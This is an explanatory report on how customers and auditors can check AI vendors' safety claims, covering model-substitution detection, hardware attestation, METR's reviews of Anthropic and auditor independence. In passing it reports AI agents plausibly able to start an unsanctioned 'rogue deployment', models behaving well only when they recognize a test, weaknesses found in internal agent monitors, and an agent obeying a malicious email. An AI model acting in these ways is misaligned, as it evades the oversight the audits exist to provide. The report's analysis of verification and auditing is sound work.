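| Substitute model | Short answers | Longer answers, host's usual settings |
|---|---|---|
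| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% |

The 0% is the most worrying figure for anyone checking a safety claim. If a host kept using the previous release for some requests, its customers would get older safeguards and the audit might miss it. Even when the old release supplied a quarter of the longer answers, the researchers detected it only 7% of the time. They detected the same model much more often when it came from another host, so detection depends on how a host runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. The researchers assembled the mixtures themselves, so the table doesn't measure how often real hosts cheat.

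An agent's choice of tools is another kind of evidence about which model is running. *AgentProv* (2026) compared these choices and detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models. It also warns that tests based on text can wrongly flag an honest provider of an agent service.

### Resold access and Moonshot's verifier

Some unofficial services resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developer does not offer them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. They audited three of them, testing eight models on each. They did not have the closed models' weights, so they used each developer's official service as the reference.

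Zhang and colleagues identified the models by fingerprinting, in which a program sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed. Two services' "GPT-5" most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In tests on endpoints whose models were known, the method wrongly failed those serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, false failures would average fewer than one in 24 endpoints, so error is unlikely to explain the result. But a fingerprint match is only probable evidence of which model a reseller used, and it does not show that the reseller intended to deceive anyone.

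The differences also affected safety tests. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's service but only about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another attack, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 through one reseller. A researcher who used a reseller could report that a model was safer or more dangerous than it was.

Identifying the model was not enough to predict its performance. The fingerprint test identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84% on the official service to about 37% on theirs. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, but it tests the method in a controlled setting where the true share is known.

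Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, first released a program that replays its prompts on another company's service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program compares when the model calls tools, and what it sends them, with results from Moonshot's own service.

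Moonshot later found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the early problems to incorrect settings and announces a broader verifier with six checks. The checks cover settings, images, long mathematical answers, tool use and coding, and took about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs (specialized AI processors) each. Moonshot plans to publish hosts' results on a leaderboard. None of the checks measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so a host could probably pass with weakened refusals if the model remained good at mathematics and coding.

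### Closed models

If the developer of a closed model hosts it, outsiders have nothing independent to compare it with. For example, OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can check a reseller against OpenAI's official service but have no copy of the model to check that service against.

Outside testers can save a service's answers on one date and test later answers against them, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This can show that the service has changed since a safety test, which is useful if the vendor has not announced an update, but it cannot show that the service matched the model in the system card to begin with. An auditor could test for that with a copy of the weights, but only if the vendor provided one.

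Customers may also be unable to control the prompts and settings these tests require. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore tries to identify models from the reasoning summaries that some services display. A vendor can still change or remove those summaries, so better evidence of what a closed service is running has to come from the vendor's own machines.

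### Attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that keeps the machine's operator from reading or changing the program inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs this hash with a secret key designed never to leave the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

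The user's device checks that the signature came from genuine hardware, then looks for the hash in a public log of approved software. If the hash is there, the device encrypts the request so that only that enclave can read it. Otherwise, it sends nothing. The log is append-only, so the vendor cannot quietly delete or replace an old entry.

Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to use personal data only to answer the request, keep none of it afterward and give even its own administrators no access. A user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software listed in Apple's public log. Apple also publishes the software. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*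 (2024), researchers can check the log, inspect a release and run it on a Mac.

This is much stronger evidence than a privacy policy, but it has gaps. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so devices may trust a version that no outsider has yet examined. Apple also designs the chips that sign the attestations, so anyone checking whether Apple is being deceptive must rely partly on Apple's own hardware. An outside observer does monitor part of the process for checking servers.

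Apple reduced its reliance on any one manufacturer in 2026, when it extended the system to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA and Intel processors and a Google security chip. For components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software. Apple also logs all the hardware in the system. Apple said it would phase in the protections during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

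Attestation in this system can prove which software handled a request, and researchers can then check whether that software keeps user data. Attestation cannot show that the model's answers are safe. If the software included a filter for dangerous requests, attestation could prove that the server had loaded it, but someone would still have to test how many dangerous requests the filter missed.

The method could also cover system prompts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A similar arrangement for Grok would let outsiders check whether xAI was using its published prompt. But in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the four large vendors studied offered attested answers through its developer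 interface, and estimated that the technology needed about two to three more years of integration work.

The computing overhead seems too small to explain this. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 with and without the secure environment. With 64 simultaneous requests, the secure version produced 2.9% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin answering. With one request at a time, it produced 15% less text per second. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for one with 70 billion. A vendor would also have to redesign its service and publish information about its software, which may well be the greater obstacle.

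### Linking a test result to a model

Attestation can also prove that a particular model was evaluated on a particular test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for companies that do not want to share their weights with auditors and auditors who do not want to reveal their questions.

The company can first compress its model inside an enclave, and the hardware certifies that the smaller model came from the original. Next, the company loads the encrypted model into an enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that includes hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. When a customer later uses the service, another enclave checks that the model has the same hash. It then returns each answer with an attestation linking that answer to the audited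 model and its score.

Most audits lack the last step. It would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick, because the released version's hash would not have matched that of the version on the leaderboard. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, and a changed hash could trigger this. They propose AI Assurance Levels for audits, and proof of which system is running would help with the higher levels.

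However, the optional first step weakens the guarantee. Schnabl and colleagues would let a company deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. The hardware can prove how the two are related, but not that they behave alike. In their trial, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full model. The rates of toxic responses were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but a company would need to test this again for each model and each kind of harm.

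The prototype was also slow and expensive, because its enclave could not use a GPU:

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. However, the second figure compares an ordinary processor outside the enclave with the GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times for a version that uses secure GPUs, and Cai and colleagues' measurements suggest that the overhead could be lower for a model that fits on one GPU.

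An attested score proves that the model took the test and that nobody altered the result, but not that the test was any good. An auditor could write easy questions, and outsiders might not find out, because the questions can remain secret. If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, the enclave would still certify its good behavior. Customers must also trust the enclave's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several enclave systems.

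### Checking samples of the computation

A very large model may not fit in an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the provider run the model on ordinary hardware and checking parts of the work afterward. The method divides the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation, into blocks. As the model runs, the provider saves the values that pass from each block to the next and sends the customer hashes of them, so it cannot later change the saved values without being caught.

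The customer later chooses some blocks at random. An enclave loads only those blocks, repeats their calculations and compares the results with the saved values, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer learns whether the results match but never sees the weights. The same method can check whether a provider fine-tuned a model with the agreed data and settings.

The chance that a customer will catch a provider cheating depends on how much of the work the provider altered. Suppose a provider tampers with one of the 20 blocks in every request, and the customer checks two blocks per request. Checking one request has a 10% chance of finding the problem, and checking 20 requests raises that to about 88%. A provider that replaced the whole model would be much easier to catch, because almost any block would give the wrong values.

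Jin and colleagues tested the system on real secure hardware and describe the overhead as modest. Their method requires the provider to publish a hash of the model in advance, and all later checks refer to that hash. If the provider published the hash of a model that no one had tested for safety, every check could pass and customers would still know nothing about the model's safety.

### Reproducible builds

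A hash shows which file a server loaded, but not what the program in that file does. Researchers can learn much of this from the source code, provided they know that the file came from that code. A reproducible build lets them check this, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file with the same hash. Ordinary builds often produce different files from the same code for innocent reasons, such as the compiler inserting the time or a folder name.

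In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the operator publishes the enclave's software and build scripts so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare hashes. Apple publishes the finished software for Private Cloud Compute but only some of the security-critical source code. Researchers therefore cannot rebuild the whole system and must analyze much of it as machine code, which is slower and makes problems easier to miss. Mithril Security's *Apple Announcing Private Cloud Compute* calls the system "partially verifiable" for this reason. Mithril offers its own tools for secure AI services, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but Apple's description supports the criticism.

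Reproducible builds work much better for the software around a model than for the model itself. To rebuild the weights, a researcher would need the training data and the computing power to repeat the training, and small differences in calculation could still change the result. Even an exact match would not help much, because nobody can read a safety rule in the weights as they could in source code.

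### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a vendor prove that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights or asking customers to trust a chip manufacturer. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a hash-like value that fixes the weights it will use. With each answer, it produces a proof that it ran the model correctly with those weights. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment.

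Generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Later systems can handle language models, but Jin and colleagues report up to 15 minutes of overhead per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take more than five days. Most people probably use much larger models, so vendors cannot yet provide such proofs for ordinary conversations.

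Sampling can reduce the computation that cryptographic checks require. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies verifiable computation to a small fraction of requests and does not need secure hardware. In the paper's experiments, this reduced throughput by less than 1% and reliably distinguished honest providers from those that substituted or quantized models, or overcharged for tokens.

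The method is meant to catch providers that cheat to save money, who must cheat often to make it worthwhile. If a provider switched to a less restricted model for one favored customer, the method might never sample that customer's requests. Proving every request would close that gap, but a proof only confirms the calculation, so it would still be valid if the committed model gave someone instructions for making a nerve agent.

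## Giving outside inspectors access inside the company

Attestation can link a safety test to a particular model, but it does not show whether the company ran the test fairly or left out a bad result. An inspector with access to the company's records and staff can look into both. The inspector may also see unreleased models that the company uses internally, which customers cannot test.

METR (2026) shows the limits of testing from outside. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through the developer interface before its release. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to set one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across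 earlier models and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

An inspection can also be right about one product and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose flagship product has good controls but whose internal tools have broader permissions and weaker controls. A company may also protect its developer interface well but store its model weights carelessly. A thief could then run the stolen model without any of the safeguards the inspector approved.

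They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If the company's chips were busy for far more hours than its known projects would require, it may have trained a model it has not shown the auditors. Interviews can reveal whether staff completed a safety checklist before a release or afterward.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

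| Level | Time and access | What the audit can find | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; developer interface, several versions of the model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
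| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
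| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how honest the auditor assumes the company to be. At AAL-2, an auditor reruns some of the company's tests to confirm that it described them correctly. If a company misreported two of its 20 tests, an auditor who reruns five at random has about a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two. Rerunning tests from the company's list cannot reveal a test the company left off. The auditor would need other evidence of that test, such as a computing log or a remark in an interview.

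Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 achievable when they wrote and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

One obstacle to AAL-3 is that the auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power, with cryptographic records of what each large training run produced. This is technically hard, and a company could defeat it by leaving machines out of the records. At AAL-4, auditors would also have to rule out hardware tampering, partly by destroying sample chips to examine them. They would probably need a government's involvement and, in some cases, security clearances. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon,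 but they called both dates uncertain.

### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR also compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and judged that the redactions were justified on balance, something ordinary readers could not have checked.

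METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of the argument. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text.

In May, METR accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

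Anthropic shared the survey questions with METR, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains their weaknesses. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help rule a risk threshold in or out, which may have influenced their answers.

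Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but not the employees who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard.

But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue in its original review, then prepared an updated version that left it out because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic supplied the information itself, so the miscount looks more like carelessness than concealment. Still, readers of the public documents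 could not have found it, because Anthropic's system card disclosed that five employees had first answered differently but not that one of them never gave a direct answer.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research before that point. If models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress might become much faster even if people still chose the direction.

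METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model in February.

Anthropic had the right to redact or veto METR's review, and did neither. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared.

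### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that used different terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information could appear in a joint public report, which METR released in May.

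The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Customers could not have investigated this from their own accounts, because the investigation depended on access to unreleased models and internal monitoring.

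None of the four companies had the right to approve the joint report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether other companies joined and then left.

METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering statements that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but a buyer choosing between the four companies would have wanted those comparisons.

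### The October and November reviews

METR later published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Reviewers who see only the internal report can check whether its arguments are coherent, but they can't check them against the company's logs.

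The November review drew on far more non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But they mean Anthropic may have been wrong about its own threshold even though it was right about the overall risk.

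METR could also compare the public report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

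METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was not false, because it matched the company's best estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two that estimate was or how uncertain it was.

METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

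Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

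The team's judgment therefore mattered a great deal, but readers could see only part of the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

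Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold the details, but without them, readers who doubt METR's estimate cannot recalculate it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

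Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September, and the company had signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

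In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, published on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Сизов (2026) reports that the six can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. The company can still require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

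These terms are better than METR's earlier reviews had. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The embedded team's reports may therefore include more evidence, depending on how broadly Anthropic reads the new categories. The company describes information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, and METR would need that information to show how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

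Employee-like access goes well beyond what an AAL-1 audit requires. It falls short of AAL-3, which would let auditors examine any system, process or decision they chose, because an ordinary employee usually can't demand another department's records.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about working together on evaluation. Repeatable tests would also make it easier to replace the evaluator, because a new team could rerun the old team's tests and compare the results.

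Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and with the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will do most of Accenture's part. It will test models and their safeguards, try to break them, and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

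That money could help train many more evaluators. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damaging finding about a major supplier could be awkward for the rest of its business. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between a firm's auditing and its consulting. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

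### OpenAI, Google and government testers

OpenAI has opened parts of its work to outsiders. METR made recommendations on how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss open-weight models for dangerous abilities in 2025, and it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. It also investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic have each let outside researchers spend several weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor their internal agents, and the researchers found new weaknesses at both companies.

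Google gave METR access to its most capable internal model for the pilot in February and March, on the terms that let any participant withdraw without announcing it. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It also lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has piloted risk assessments with. A completed pilot is useful evidence about the period it covered, but a buyer cannot assume inspectors still have the same access.

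Government institutes have tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues report that a few of these collaborations have covered a model's written reasoning or internal documents as well as ordinary prompts and outputs. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried running tests in secure enclaves with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in production.

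At the end of 2025, participation in third-party assessments was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. The contracts were usually confidential. A customer who reads that a government institute tested a model also needs to know which version the institute tested, what it saw and whether it could publish a bad result.

### Doubts about independence

SE Gyges published the most thorough objection to Anthropic's plan a month before the company announced METR's access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

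Gyges also sees financial ties between METR and AI companies. METR refuses cash payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the money Coefficient gave the RAND program was meant for METR all along but concedes that this is unproven.

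Even a completely independent METR would be small. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges rejects Anthropic's comparison of this arrangement to bank supervision because a bank can't expel a government supervisor.

METR's published findings are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It reported that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate in May and that the company had plausibly crossed its warning threshold in November. But in both cases it agreed that the overall risk was low. An honest evaluator would have reached that conclusion if the risk really was low, but an overly friendly one might have reached it too. A better test would be a case where METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagrees.

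The staffing objection depends on what the inspectors are supposed to do. Six people are too few to watch everything at a company of Anthropic's size, but they can check a specific claim, as METR did when it asked about 16 survey answers. Money is also becoming less of a constraint for METR, which raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026.

Gyges is right that access at the company's discretion is weaker than a legal power of inspection. If Anthropic expelled METR, the public would probably hear about it, and the company would have to explain itself. This is some deterrent, but it works less well against small refusals, such as declining a request for one set of logs, because they may never become public.

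Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, offered a different answer to the worry about friendly evaluators. She argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator was competent and tough enough without trusting its judgment on difficult questions, though they would still have to trust that it was not lying.

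Cotra also doubts that auditors can verify much yet. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that investigators should first produce better evidence. Her argument is persuasive for that kind of risk, where nobody has settled on how to measure the danger. It applies less to a claim such as "staff followed the release checklist", which an auditor could confirm from dated records.

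Cotra asked evaluators to let readers form their own views. Six weeks later, METR had to redact most of its best evidence from its November assessment, which shows how hard her standard is to meet. The objections about social ties and money matter more when evidence is redacted, because readers have little except the evaluator's reputation to rely on.

Companies also have reasons to be careful about whom they admit. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information and called both incidents near-misses.

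METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. Giving inspectors a company laptop, as Anthropic has done, also keeps more of the sensitive material on the company's systems, but the company may be able to see what its inspectors are looking at. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments that prevent this, so that a company cannot learn the auditor's tests and prepare for them.

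### Who pays and who accredits

Financial auditing has faced the same problems for much longer. American companies with publicly traded shares must pay an independent firm to audit their accounts. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress kept this payment arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditing firms, inspects their work and can penalize them.

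AI evaluators have no equivalent of that board. Brundage and colleagues propose creating one, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period when people move between an AI company and its auditor. They also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot pick the auditor with the most lenient terms.

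Some rules from finance would be hard to copy. Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Very few companies develop the most advanced AI. An auditor whose only clients were five of these companies, all paying the same amount, would get 20% of its fees from each and could meet the usual limit only by finding other kinds of clients.

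Payment is a harder problem still. A contract can say that the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor may still worry that a bad report will lose it next year's work. Brundage and colleagues would require somebody other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing fees. But it still needs access, and it says the need to stay on good terms with companies influenced the design of its pilot and some of its judgments.

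Financial auditors also have established responses when a client withholds evidence. They can qualify their opinion, which warns readers that the accounts may be unreliable, or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a similar adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. METR has started to include redaction statements in its reports, but buyers have no rule for what to conclude from a heavily redacted report.

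### Compliance certificates

Many AI vendors offer business customers a certificate or compliance report, which is cheaper than an inspection and usually covers much less. A SOC 2 report, such as the one HubSpot cites, gives an accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's data controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers more of how a company assigns responsibility and handles risk, but certification does not mean that a particular model passed a safety test.

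| | Audit of a listed American company | METR's team at Anthropic | SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it happens | The law requires it | Anthropic agreed to it | Customers often ask for it |
| Who pays the inspector | The company | METR's donors; AI companies also supply free model use | The vendor |
| Who checks the inspector | A national oversight board | No accrediting body | The accounting profession, through peer review |
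| What outsiders can read | The accounts and the auditor's opinion | METR's reports, after any redactions | Often only a badge; customers can usually get the report under a confidentiality agreement |

The vendor normally decides which systems and which optional criteria a SOC 2 report covers. A customer who sees only the SOC 2 badge cannot tell whether the report covers the AI agent or whether the auditor noted any exceptions. The full report contains this information and the name of the accounting firm, which the customer can look up.

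A certificate can be accurate but have little to do with the safety claim beside it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a vendor reviews which employees can open customer files and promptly removes employees' access when they leave. The vendor's agent could still send one of those files to a stranger after reading a malicious instruction in an email.

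## What lawsuits, investigations and incident reports brought out

METR works inside Anthropic on terms the company accepted, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Courts and regulators don't need a company's agreement. In the United States, they can order it to hand over emails, test results and source code, and they can question its employees under oath. This lets them see evidence that no customer could get by using the product, such as a bad test result the company left out of its marketing.

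How much a legal document proves depends on how far the case went. A complaint contains only allegations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can file one when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. Companies often settle at that point and accept restrictions without admitting anything. Less often, a company admits the facts, as the self-driving car company Cruise did, or a jury decides them, as in a case against Tesla. California's Attorney General has not even confirmed an investigation into The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

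### The reasonable-basis rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, the FTC requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Evidence gathered afterward does not count. How much evidence the company needs depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do.

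The rule makes some claims much easier to challenge. Suppose a vendor gives its chatbot 50 dangerous requests, sees it refuse them all, and advertises a failure rate below 1%. Fifty refusals support an upper bound of only about 6%, so the vendor had no adequate basis for its claim, even if the true rate later turns out to be 0.5%. The FTC could ask for the test records and check their dates without having to measure the true rate.

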